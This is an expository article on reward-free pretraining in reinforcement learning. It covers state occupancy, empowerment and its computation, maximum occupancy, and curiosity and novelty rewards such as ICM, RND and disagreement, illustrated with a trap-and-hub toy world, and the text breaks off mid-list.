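# Reward-free exploration and skill-discovery pretraining for tasks not yet known

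## Preparing an agent before its task is known

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward from its environment. Designers usually write the reward before training begins. In reward-free exploration and skill discovery, the agent first spends a long time acting in an environment without any information about its future task, and learns the task only afterwards. If the early practice was useful, the agent should then learn the task faster.

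The motive is largely practical. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) introduced a benchmark for this kind of training in *URLB*, in response to reinforcement learning's tendency to produce agents that can solve only the one task they trained on. Language and vision models had by then got around a similar difficulty by learning first from large amounts of unlabelled data and adapting to particular uses later. In *The unsupervised reinforcement learning benchmark*, Laskin and Yarats (2022) point out that this approach does not transfer directly, because a language model learns from a fixed body of text, while an agent's own behaviour determines which data it sees. An agent that stands still gathers data only about standing still, so it needs some reason to move, and the methods in this field differ mainly in the reason they supply.

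### The basic vocabulary

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. The textbook account is *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent observes the current state and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of -3 whenever the battery dies and someone has to rescue it.

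The model separates the dynamics, which determine how likely each next state is given the current state and action, from the reward function, which determines what is rewarded. Training before the task is known depends on being able to change the reward function without changing the dynamics. For example, the same office and battery would serve a robot whose job was to deliver post.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns to every state a probability for each available action. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that follow from a given moment, usually with a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

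return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still matter. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return when it starts in that state and follows that policy. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state.

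Many tasks break into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. At the end of an episode, the environment resets to a starting state that doesn't depend on how the episode ended, so nothing an agent does is irreversible across the whole of training. A simulated robot that falls into a pit may be stuck there for the rest of the episode, but it starts the next one back on its feet.

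One more quantity describes where a policy takes the agent. State occupancy is the share of time, usually discounted, that a policy spends in each state:

occupancy of s = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …]

Here P(s₂ = s), for example, is the probability that the agent is in state s after two steps, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent interpretation that is easier to picture. If the policy is stopped after a random number of steps, with long runs less likely than short ones, the occupancy of a region is the probability that the agent stops there. Occupancy describes a single policy, whereas state coverage is how much of the reachable state space the agent visits over the whole of training, during which its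 policy may change many times.

### Two phases

The first phase is reward-free pretraining, in which the agent acts in the environment without receiving a task reward, the reward that defines the job designers will finally judge it on. Despite the name, most methods do give the agent an intrinsic reward, which the training program computes from the agent's own experience without reference to any task, for instance from how unfamiliar a state is. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, borrow the distinction between the two kinds of reward from psychology, with the example of a student who does mathematics homework because it is interesting and a classmate who does it for the grade.

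In the second phase, the designers reveal a task reward and the agent adapts to it. Tasks whose rewards appear only after pretraining are called downstream tasks. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (Chandrasekar and Machado, 2026) describes the two phases as M steps without any reward function, followed by N steps to solve the task, with N far smaller than M. In the benchmark of Laskin and colleagues, pretraining lasts up to two million steps and adaptation lasts 100,000. For example, a simulated two-legged walker pretrains once and must then learn to stand, walk, flip or run, each from its own reward.

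The agent's adaptation score excludes those two million pretraining steps. This makes sense if many tasks will share one round of pretraining, which Pratticò and colleagues describe as an upfront investment to spread over later tasks. For a single task, excluding the steps would understate how much training the agent needed.

In the usual set-up, a task "not yet known" has the same states, actions and dynamics as the pretraining environment, and only the reward is new. A simulated walker, for example, keeps the same body and floor. During pretraining, the agent can therefore learn which outcomes are possible, but not which ones will be rewarded.

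### What pretraining leaves behind

Something has to pass from the first phase to the second, and researchers have tried several candidates. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) lists data, skills and behaviours, value functions, and models of the environment's dynamics. The survey *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) emphasises good representations of the world and reusable skills. A coarser division into three is more useful for a question about open options, because it separates what an agent knows or can do from what it tends to do.

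The first product is data about the environment. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, discard the pretrained policy. Their exploring agent records which state followed each action, typically over a million steps. When a task arrives, a program adds to every entry the reward that the new task would have given, a step known as relabelling. A second learning algorithm then learns a policy from the relabelled record without acting in the environment again. A learned model of the dynamics is a similar product, since it condenses the same information and can also be reused for different rewards. *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this approach has the advantage of using what the agent encountered at any point in training, including places its final policy no longer visits. Relabelling requires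 a reward that can be computed from stored records. Pratticò and colleagues object that in many tasks success is apparent only when the agent actually reaches the goal, in which case there is no reward to attach.

The second product is a repertoire of behaviours, or the network weights that encode them. A skill is one behaviour in a learned set, and the designer or a higher-level policy selects it by giving the agent's policy a code. Chandrasekar and Machado's system learns a continuous library of skills and a further policy that combines them in sequence. In the benchmark of Laskin and colleagues, the agent's network weights carry over as a starting point for further training, and the program deletes the recorded experience before adaptation begins.

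An agent can visit much of an environment during pretraining and still end up with a policy that visits little of it. In a small simulated world of rooms joined by corridors, Pratticò and colleagues compared everything that several exploration methods had visited during pretraining with 50 runs of a single policy taken from late in the process. The pretraining data was often diverse, while the policy concentrated on one region at a time. In a separate maze test with images as input, the final policies from four of the five existing methods they tried reached about a quarter of the maze or less, while random movement reached about three quarters. These results mean that wide coverage during training is poor evidence of how the finished agent behaves. They don't show that exploration methods fail in general, because the environments were deliberately simple and the team's own method did better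 than random movement.

The third product is a tendency to move to states that offer many options. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) studies empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future states, and distinguishes two policies. One makes the fullest use of the options in the agent's present state, while the other travels towards states that offer more options. Both gave a head start on later tasks in the study's grid world, but only the second shows option-keeping, a preference, other things equal, for states from which more outcomes can still be reached.

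A habit of keeping options open and a repertoire of skills are both stored in network weights, so their location doesn't distinguish them. An agent has the habit if it regularly chooses the move that leaves more options open when two moves are otherwise equally good. Neither a complete record of the environment nor the ability to reach any place on request shows whether an agent does this.

### The trap and the hub

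To illustrate the difference, suppose an agent begins each episode at a start state with two actions, left and right. Left leads to a trap it cannot leave, and right leads to a hub. At the hub, the agent can stay or enter room A, B or C. Once it enters a room, it cannot leave.

| Place | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|
| Start | Go left to the trap or right to the hub |
| Trap | Remain |
| Hub | Remain, or enter A, B or C |
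| Room A, B or C | Remain |

There are five resting places, where the agent can remain until the episode ends: the trap, the hub and the three rooms. Exactly one gives a reward of 1, the other four give no reward, and each is equally likely to be the rewarded one. When the episode ends, the agent returns to the start from wherever it is.

Complete data here would record where every action leads, including the step into the trap. Because episodes reset, the agent can gather all of it by trying a different route each time. A complete repertoire would hold five behaviours, one for each resting place, including the trap. Under a method that rewards breadth, the trap is another outcome to master, and an agent that never went there would have a gap in its training. An agent with the option-keeping habit would instead go right and stay in the hub until it had some reason to choose a room. An agent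 could have all the data and all five behaviours without preferring either direction.

When the agent learns the reward also matters. If it learns which place is rewarded before its first move, it can go straight there and gains nothing extra from keeping its options open. If it has to choose between left and right before it finds out, open options can help, since going left commits it to one outcome and going right does not. In both cases the task is unknown in the loose sense that nobody knew the reward during pretraining.

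### From paying for breadth to paying for tasks

Now suppose an agent trains on many tasks with ordinary multitask reward. Each task has its own reward, and the agent gets no intrinsic reward for novelty, skills or open options. Would it still learn to keep its options open?

Even if agents with broad experience or open options do well on tasks they have never seen, it doesn't follow that training on many different tasks will push any agent to seek breadth or keep its options open. Pretraining methods reward breadth directly, whether as new states, distinguishable behaviours or control over outcomes. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) goes further and adds to the current task's reward a bonus for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. When an agent trained with such a bonus keeps its options open, the bonus explains why. Ordinary multitask reward has no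 such bonus, so an agent trained on it would keep its options open only if doing so helped it earn task reward.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to reward a chess program for winning and not for subgoals such as controlling the centre of the board, because the program might otherwise pursue the subgoal and lose the game. A program rewarded only for winning may still learn to control the centre if doing so helps it win. Similarly, an agent might learn to keep its options open without being rewarded for that directly. But it can only learn this if closing options too early lowers its reward in training, and resets or early knowledge of the task can remove that penalty.

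Some evidence also suggests that task reward alone produces narrow experience. Yarats and colleagues found that data from a simulated walker rewarded only for standing was poor for learning to walk, run or flip, and that data from reward-free exploration worked better for all three. However, the experiment used only one task reward, so it provides little evidence about agents trained with many.

It is unclear how much we can infer about agents that receive only task rewards from the success of methods that reward breadth. That success may not come from keeping options open, since better data or a wider repertoire could produce the same gain. Even if it does, ordinary multitask reward may not lead an agent to learn to keep its options open when nothing rewards this directly.

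## Empowerment as a reward for control over the future

Of the intrinsic rewards researchers have tried, empowerment comes closest to rewarding an agent directly for having options. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 and developed it further in 2008. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have never worked out when they might need it. Empowerment quantifies this kind of preparedness by measuring how much an agent's actions can change what it will later observe. It depends on the environment's dynamics and on the agent's sensors and actions, but not on any task.

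### Measuring influence in bits

The measure comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to study communication. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after one learns X. Mutual information is the difference between the two, or how much X reveals about Y:

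I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Now suppose X is the signal a sender puts into a noisy telephone line and Y is what comes out at the other end. The line fixes how likely each output is for each input, but the sender decides how often to use each signal, and some mixtures get more information through than others. Channel capacity is the mutual information under the best mixture:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

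Empowerment treats the environment as the line. The agent's next n actions are the input, and the state it observes afterwards is the output:

empowerment of s = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | S₀ = s)

In the original version, the agent chooses the whole sequence of actions in advance and doesn't react to anything along the way, which makes empowerment easier to calculate.

The maximum matters because many actions may do the same thing. Jung, Polani and Stone (2010), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the example of a state with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one place and the last to another. An agent choosing uniformly at random would nearly always reach the same place, and its actions would carry less than a tenth of a bit. If it chose the odd action half the time, they would carry a full bit, the correct amount for two distinct choices.

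In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one state. H(Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ) is then zero, and the mutual information is just the entropy of the final state. That entropy is highest when the agent spreads its choices evenly over every state it can reach, so

empowerment of s = log₂ (number of states reachable from s in n steps)

The trap-and-hub world gives the following values.

| Place | Reachable in one step | Empowerment, one step | Empowerment, two steps |
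|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Trap, hub | 1 bit | 2.3 bits |
| Trap | Trap | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Hub | Hub, A, B, C | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Room A, B or C | The same room | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With two steps, the start scores higher than the hub because the agent can reach all five resting places from it. The trap adds as much to this total as a room does, because empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes at a chosen moment, regardless of whether they are desirable or the agent could go anywhere afterwards.

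### From a measurement to a reward

Empowerment is a property of states, and it becomes an intrinsic reward when the training program rewards the agent with the empowerment of each state it visits. With one-step empowerment as its reward, the agent in the example goes right and then stays in the hub, receiving 2 bits at every step. It never enters a room, because a room gives no reward. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns what the agent could do. The mixture of actions that achieves the maximum is used to calculate empowerment, and the agent need not act on it.

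As with a bonus for future tasks, the agent keeps its options open here because its designers wrote that preference into the objective. Salge and colleagues discuss how the habit might also arise without such a reward. They hypothesise that natural evolution has produced organisms that act as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal, though existing work doesn't settle the question. Evolution selects for reproduction, so option-keeping would then have emerged from a different objective. A related hypothesis is that adaptation raises an organism's empowerment. One way to test this would be to evolve simulated agents for some other purpose and track their empowerment as they adapt.

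According to the same paper, empowerment is clearly the wrong reward when the state a designer wants is not highly empowered, because the agent won't seek it. In the example, an agent with this reward would never deliver anything to room A.

### What empowerment picks out in small worlds

Klyubin and colleagues first demonstrated empowerment in a maze of 10 by 10 cells, where the agent could move in four directions or wait. They calculated it over five steps, which allow 3,125 action sequences. Empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to between 11 and 46 reachable cells. The cells with the highest empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to all the others, even though the calculation covered only five steps.

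Another of their experiments used an open grid with a box in it. When the agent could push the box and see where it was, empowerment rose near the box, because different routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same in every cell. An immovable box lowered empowerment around it by blocking the agent's way. Empowerment therefore depends on the agent's sensors as well as its actions, because it includes only influence that the agent can observe.

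The choice of horizon also changes the result. With one step, only walls right beside the agent affect a cell's score. With 100 steps, the agent can reach every cell of the maze from every other, so all cells score the same and an agent seeking empowerment has no reason to move. A designer who picks a useful horizon has supplied some knowledge of the environment, even without specifying a task.

Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a taxi in a 5-by-5 grid. A passenger waits at one of four stops to go to another. The taxi can move in four directions, though it sometimes goes the wrong way, and it can also pick up or drop off the passenger. Counting the passenger's position and destination, this world has 500 states. Empowerment was high in the centre and low in the corners. It also rose around the stop where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was aboard, around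 the destination, although nobody had specified a reward for deliveries. The pick-up and drop-off actions have an effect only at those stops, and a successful drop-off also returns the taxi to the centre. Empowerment therefore rose at the useful places because the designers had built a world in which useful actions have distinctive effects.

### How to compute it

In a noisy world, counting reachable states is not enough, because two actions may lead to overlapping sets of outcomes. The standard method for small worlds is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which searches for the best mixture of actions in four steps:

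1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence a, calculate how far its outcomes stand out from the current average: d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)], where p(s) is the probability of outcome s under the current mixture.
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the average of d(a) stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

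In the example with 100 actions, the odd action's outcome starts with a probability of 0.01, so the algorithm multiplies that action's weight by 100, raising it from 0.01 to 1. The combined weight of the other 99 actions rises from 0.99 to 1. After rescaling, the odd action has a probability of 0.5, which is optimal.

Empowerment is hard to compute because there are so many possible action sequences. Five possible actions at each of ten steps give nearly 10 million sequences, and in Jung and colleagues' version the work in each round grows with the square of that number. The algorithm also needs the probability of every outcome, so the designer must supply a model of the dynamics or the agent must learn one. When states are continuous and there is no noise, empowerment can be infinite, because a single real number can carry unlimited information. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little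 random noise and estimate the averages from samples.

For larger problems, Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende (2015) developed a variational approximation, which replaces the exact quantity with a bound that a neural network can learn. The network acts as a decoder. Given the starting state s and the later state s′, it assigns a probability q(a | s, s′) to each action sequence that might have led from one to the other. The standard bound of this type is

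I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(A | s, S′)

The two sides are equal when the decoder's probabilities are right, and any error makes the right-hand side smaller. Suppose an agent at the hub chooses its four actions equally often, so that H(A | s) is 2 bits. A perfect decoder gives the correct action a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the estimate is 2 bits. If the decoder gives the correct action a probability of 1/2, the estimate falls to 1 bit. If it is untrained and gives each action a probability of 1/4, the estimate is 0, and the hub appears to offer as few options as the trap. An agent that follows such estimates may avoid a place because its decoder has had little training there.

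Skill-discovery algorithms similarly train a decoder to recognise which skill the agent is using, but they don't send the agent to states with many options. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) write in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that they know of no earlier method that maximises the original form of empowerment at scale in high-dimensional, continuous environments.

### Balancing a pole

Pole balancing is the best-known demonstration that empowerment can produce purposeful-looking behaviour. Klyubin and colleagues studied it in 2008 with known dynamics and a simplified set of states. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version. A pole is hinged to a cart on a track, and the agent can push the cart gently or hard in either direction, or do nothing. If the pole tilts by more than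 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of the track, the system enters a state it can never leave.

At each step, the agent moved to the reachable state with the highest three-step empowerment. It kept the pole nearly upright with constant small corrections. The upright position is unstable, so a small push can send the pole either way, and the agent has more influence over the outcome there than anywhere else.

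For comparison, the researchers trained another agent with an ordinary reward of 1 for every step before the system failed. It also kept the pole near upright, and the two agents followed similar paths. They behaved alike because losing control and losing reward are the same event in this task. Jung and colleagues make a related observation about their own control problems, where the aim is always to keep a system "alive" for as long as possible. Success on such problems is weak evidence that the method would work on tasks where an agent must give up options to earn its reward.

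### Having options and using them

Ji and colleagues distinguish two quantities that are both called empowerment, one for reaching a position of control and one for exercising that control. In their example, a hiker reaches such a position by climbing to a mountain peak, from which many trails lead down, and exercises control by taking different trails down on different days.

To make the distinction precise, they change the original definition in two ways. Instead of a fixed sequence of actions, the agent follows a skill: it receives a code Z at the start, and its policy then reacts to each state in a way that depends on the code. And instead of looking exactly n steps ahead, they stop the agent after a random number of steps, so that the discount factor γ sets the horizon and each skill has its own state occupancy. With S₊ for the state where the agent stops,

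effective empowerment = I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s), for one particular set of skills and evenly distributed codes

potential empowerment = the highest effective empowerment that any set of skills could achieve from s

Drawing codes evenly from a continuous range loses no information, because the policy can assign a larger part of the range to skills that are needed more often. With a finite set of codes, an even distribution can convey less than the best one. In a two-code example, the best mixture uses one code 40% of the time and conveys 0.32 bits, while an even split conveys 0.31.

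In the trap-and-hub world, the full set of five skills has an effective empowerment from the start that approaches 2.3 bits as γ approaches 1. It gets that high only because one of the skills leads into the trap. A policy rewarded for potential empowerment instead keeps its options open by going to the hub and staying there. According to Ji and colleagues, the methods that work at scale have maximised effective empowerment or something like it. Strong results from those methods therefore don't show what an agent gains by seeking out states with many options.

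### In what sense empowered states are central

Researchers had long noticed that highly empowered states tend to be central ones, from which other states are close. When Salge and colleagues wrote their review, nobody knew in general when this would hold. Ji and colleagues provide a proof for a particular meaning of "central". It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution p departs from another, q:

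D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s) / q(s)]

Take every state occupancy that some policy could produce from state s. Then look for a single distribution q that is as close as possible to all of them, judging closeness by the occupancy that is furthest away. The distance from q to that furthest occupancy is a kind of radius, and the theorem states that this radius equals the potential empowerment of s:

potential empowerment of s = min over q of max over reachable p of D(p ‖ q)

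If we ignore the random stopping time, the best q at the hub assigns probability 1/4 to the hub and to each room. The occupancy of an agent certain to end in room A is log₂ 4 = 2 bits from q, as are those for the other three places. From the trap only one occupancy is possible, so the radius is zero. The theorem also shows that the best skills all lie at the maximum distance from q, which is the average of their occupancies.

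However, q is a distribution over future states, not a location. The theorem shows that an empowered state has a wide range of possible futures, but whether such states are also physically central depends on the environment. In an empty 5 by 5 grid, empowerment does peak at the central cell. In a version with walls, a key at one end of a corridor opens extra areas. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment goes out of its way to pick up the key, because the key lets it reach more places, and then settles in the middle of the grid.

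Potential empowerment can be highest at bottlenecks, such as a door between two rooms. Suppose the agent repeatedly starts from s and stops at a random time, until it stops at a particular target. It needs more attempts on average if it picks a skill at random each time than if it always uses the right one. Potential empowerment equals the average saving in attempts, measured on a logarithmic scale, for the best set of skills. From the hub, the agent needs four attempts on average to end in room A if it picks randomly among four skills, and one if it uses the right skill, so the saving is log₂ 4, or 2 bits again. In grids of 8 by 8 cells with a dividing wall, the most empowered cells were at the gap in the wall when γ was 0.95. When γ was 0.5, the middles of the two rooms also scored highly, because the agent rarely had time to get far.

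### A guarantee for later tasks

None of this shows that an empowered agent will do well on a downstream task. Salge and colleagues suggested that empowerment would help with a range of goals, and Ji and colleagues proved a limited version of this claim for worlds with a finite number of states.

They draw a random reward for every state from a normal distribution with mean zero, independently of the others. In the simplest case, the variance is the same everywhere and equal to the number of states. No state is more likely than another to be valuable, and mathematicians call such a distribution isotropic, meaning the same in all directions. The agent stands at state s with a set of skills it has already learned, sees the reward and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. If J is what it earns on average over all the random rewards, then

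J ≥ I(Z; S₊ | s) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

The information here is measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). The guarantee is roughly half the information in nats.

The proof compares the agent's choice with any one skill and with the average over all skills. After seeing the reward, the agent can do at least as well as the better of the two. The agent gains more from this choice when the skill's occupancy lies further from the average, and mutual information can be high only if some skills lie far from the average.

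If only the hub's four outcomes are considered, two bits guarantee a return of about 0.7, while an agent that can pick the best of the four places earns about 2.1 on average. At the trap, the agent has no choice and its average return is zero. So the guarantee is real but loose. In Ji and colleagues' small examples, it became tighter as the agent's control grew more reliable and looser as the number of skills grew.

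The agent in this theorem is already at s when it learns the reward, and it then chooses a skill. The result therefore describes the benefit of waiting in a good state until the reward is known.

### Where the guarantee fails

A higher guarantee doesn't always mean a higher return. Ji and colleagues compare two starting states. From the first, the agent can reach either of two end states with certainty, which gives 1 bit of empowerment. From the second, it has three skills, each of which reaches its own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two targets with probability 7/60. Because the outcomes overlap, this gives only 0.57 bits. Yet the best skill earns an average return of about 0.95 from the second state and 0.80 from the first.

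Part of that gap arises because the theorem gives rewards a variance of 3 when there are three end states and 2 when there are two. With equal variances, the two-outcome state would be very slightly ahead, at 0.56 standard deviations against 0.55. But if the three skills hit their targets with probability 24/30 instead, the three-outcome state reaches 0.59 and still has only 0.66 bits of empowerment. An agent that picks the state with the highest empowerment may therefore still pass over one that would serve it better.

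A deeper problem in continuous worlds is that empowerment can be high even when the choice of skill barely affects the return. For example, with perfect sensors and γ at 0.95, 1,024 skills that take the agent to different spots, all within a millimetre of one another, provide 9.5 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes smoothly, by at most one unit per metre, the best and worst of these skills differ in return by less than 0.002. Adding more spots raises empowerment without limit but doesn't increase the return. Noise would blur some of the spots together, which is one reason earlier researchers added it. The mismatch would remain, though, because empowerment depends on whether the agent can tell outcomes apart, not on how much the differences matter.

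Biased rewards can break the link even in a finite world. Rewards may vary along some patterns, such as "more in room A and less in room B", and hardly at all along others. The guarantee shrinks with the square root of the smallest variance along any pattern, and vanishes if rewards never vary along one of them. Ji and colleagues construct a case with arbitrarily many distinguishable skills but no benefit from choosing among them. This happens if every room always gives the same reward as every other room, whatever that reward is.

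Real collections of tasks usually favour some outcomes over others, so this limit also matters for ordinary multitask reward. An agent trained on such tasks would have reason to preserve the options they reward, but not necessarily those that add the most bits of empowerment. Turner and colleagues' POWER averages the best obtainable returns instead of measuring information.

Ji and colleagues ran all their experiments in tabular worlds, which are small enough for a program to list every state and have at most a few dozen cells. They calculated empowerment from known dynamics. They did not pretrain an agent on empowerment and then train it further on new tasks.

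### Empowerment as pretraining

Schneider and colleagues did run that kind of test, also in a grid world. To avoid having to pick a single horizon, they add up empowerment over many horizons and give the longer ones less weight:

discounted empowerment of s = Σ λᵏ × (empowerment of s, k + 1 steps ahead)

The experiments used a λ of 0.95 and horizons of up to 32 steps, the length of an episode. The agent had five actions and received this quantity as its only reward during pretraining. Its downstream tasks were to reach particular goal cells.

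For two of the simpler learning algorithms, REINFORCE and a basic actor-critic method, the team trained the agent separately for every possible goal, which took 835 runs per algorithm. Pretraining and adaptation each lasted 16 million steps, one million in each of 16 parallel copies of the environment. Pretrained agents learned faster than agents trained from scratch, and the advantage was larger for REINFORCE. Pretraining a policy to move towards empowered states also gave a better starting point than pretraining one to make the fullest use of the options wherever it was. The paper shows these gains as learning curves, without a single summary figure.

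The benefit was less consistent with stronger algorithms. PPO, a widely used policy-learning method, showed no clear improvement. DQN, which learns the value of each action, learned somewhat faster and ended with better results. Schneider and colleagues suspect that empowerment stabilizes learning, and that PPO and DQN need it less because they already have their own ways to stabilize learning.

The difference could also come from what the agents observed. The PPO and DQN agents saw an image that included the goal, which changed from episode to episode, while the REINFORCE and actor-critic agents saw only their own position and had to find the goal by trial and error. A habit of moving to a well-connected cell should help more when the agent doesn't know where to go. The experiment changed the algorithm and the available information together, so it can't separate the two explanations.

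The comparison with training from scratch is also biased towards pretraining. It leaves out the 16 million pretraining steps, and it gives the pretrained agents knowledge of the environment that they had not gathered themselves, because the team calculated the empowerment values in advance from the grid's dynamics. In a noisy version of the grid, where one move in five went sideways, REINFORCE agents pretrained on five-step empowerment again learned faster than agents without pretraining.

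### Rewarding varied futures

An agent that maximises potential empowerment may reach a place with many options and never use any of them. The maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues instead rewards an agent for continuing to act in varied ways. The value of a state is

V(s) = average of Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at time t, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the next state given that action. The weights α and β determine how much each counts. A state with only one possible action and one possible result adds nothing, so the agent has a reason to avoid dead ends.

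With α at 1, β at 0 and γ at 0.9, the best policy in the trap-and-hub world goes right at the start 91% of the time. It occasionally goes left because variety at the start has value in itself. At the hub, it stays with 77% probability at each step and otherwise enters a room. An agent rewarded for one-step empowerment would always go right and never leave the hub. Both objectives favour the hub over the trap, but only empowerment gives an option the same value whether or not the agent ever takes it.

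Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues observed a similar contrast in larger worlds. On the cart, the maximum-occupancy agent let the pole swing through a wide range of angles, while the empowerment agent held it near upright. In a grid of four rooms with food in each, where the agent had to eat to keep moving, the maximum-occupancy agent visited all four rooms, while the empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of one room and the food there. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extended the comparison to a 5-by-5 grid with two food sources, where the agent had to visit a source to learn whether it held food. The maximum-occupancy agent travelled between the two, and the empowerment agent mostly stayed near one.

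Rubén Moreno-Bote, who helped develop the principle, co-wrote both papers, and they compare the agents on breadth of behaviour, which is close to what the principle rewards. The agent's response to food is more informative. It receives no reward for eating, yet it goes straight to a food source when its energy runs low, because starvation would leave it with a single action forever. It learns to eat because eating preserves its later choices, which the objective rewards directly.

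## Novelty and state coverage as training rewards

Empowerment rewards an agent for what it could do next. Many pretraining methods use rewards that are easier to compute and depend on what the agent has already seen. The simplest is a bonus that shrinks each time the agent returns to a state. If n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, a common version is

r = 1 / √n(s)

The first visit to a state earns a reward of 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Counting visits works when a program can list every state, but in a video game hardly any screen repeats exactly, so nearly every count would be 1. One family of methods instead trains a model to make predictions and rewards the agent where those predictions are poor, since they are usually worse for inputs that were rare in training. Another family rewards the agent for spreading its visits evenly over the states it can reach.

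### Prediction error and disagreement

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, introduced the intrinsic curiosity module, or ICM. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network φ, turns the observations before and after an action into two short lists of numbers, called features.
2. An inverse model guesses from the two lists which action the agent took. Training on this guess also shapes the encoder.
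3. A forward model predicts the later features from the earlier ones and the action.
4. The agent receives a reward proportional to the squared error of that prediction.

With φ̂(s′) for the predicted features and η for a scaling constant, the reward is

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The encoder is meant to discard irrelevant detail, such as leaves moving in a breeze, an example from Pathak and colleagues. No model can predict every pixel of every leaf, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels could watch the leaves forever. The leaves don't help the inverse model predict the agent's action, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. To test this, the researchers filled 40% of an agent's view of a 3D maze with white noise and also rewarded the agent for reaching a goal. With ICM, the agent still learned to reach the goal every time, while an agent that predicted pixels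 did much worse.

Random network distillation, or RND, sets the model a different problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. A target network f has random weights that never change, and a predictor f̂ learns to copy its output on the observations the agent collects. The reward is the remaining error:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor learns to match the target's arbitrary output only on observations similar to those in its training data, so a large error suggests that x is new. Prediction error can also come from randomness in what is being predicted, from a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, or from training that fails to find a good fit. RND avoids the first two problems because its target is deterministic and designers can choose one that the predictor is able to copy.

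A third method compares several models with one another. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five forward models from different starting weights and on different samples of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = average over models i of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where f̄ is the average prediction. Suppose an action tosses a coin, with tails recorded as 0 and heads as 1. Early on, the five models might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a reward of 0.08. After many tosses they all predict about 0.5 and the reward is close to zero. The squared error of each prediction stays at 0.25, because the coin never lands on 0.5.

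The variance among the predictions doesn't depend on the actual outcome, so a program can calculate it before the agent acts. Plan2Explore, the agent in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), uses this to plan in a learned model of the environment and look for places where the predictions will disagree.

### The entropy of visited states

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, start from the policy's state occupancy d. The quantity to maximise is its entropy:

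H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

This is highest when the policy spends an equal share of its time in every state. An ordinary reward function can't express the goal, because the value of visiting one state depends on how often the policy visits all the others. Hazan and colleagues therefore change the reward repeatedly:

1. Estimate the occupancy of the current mixture of policies.
2. Give each state a reward of roughly −log d(s), which is larger for states the mixture seldom visits.
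3. Find a policy that does well on this reward.
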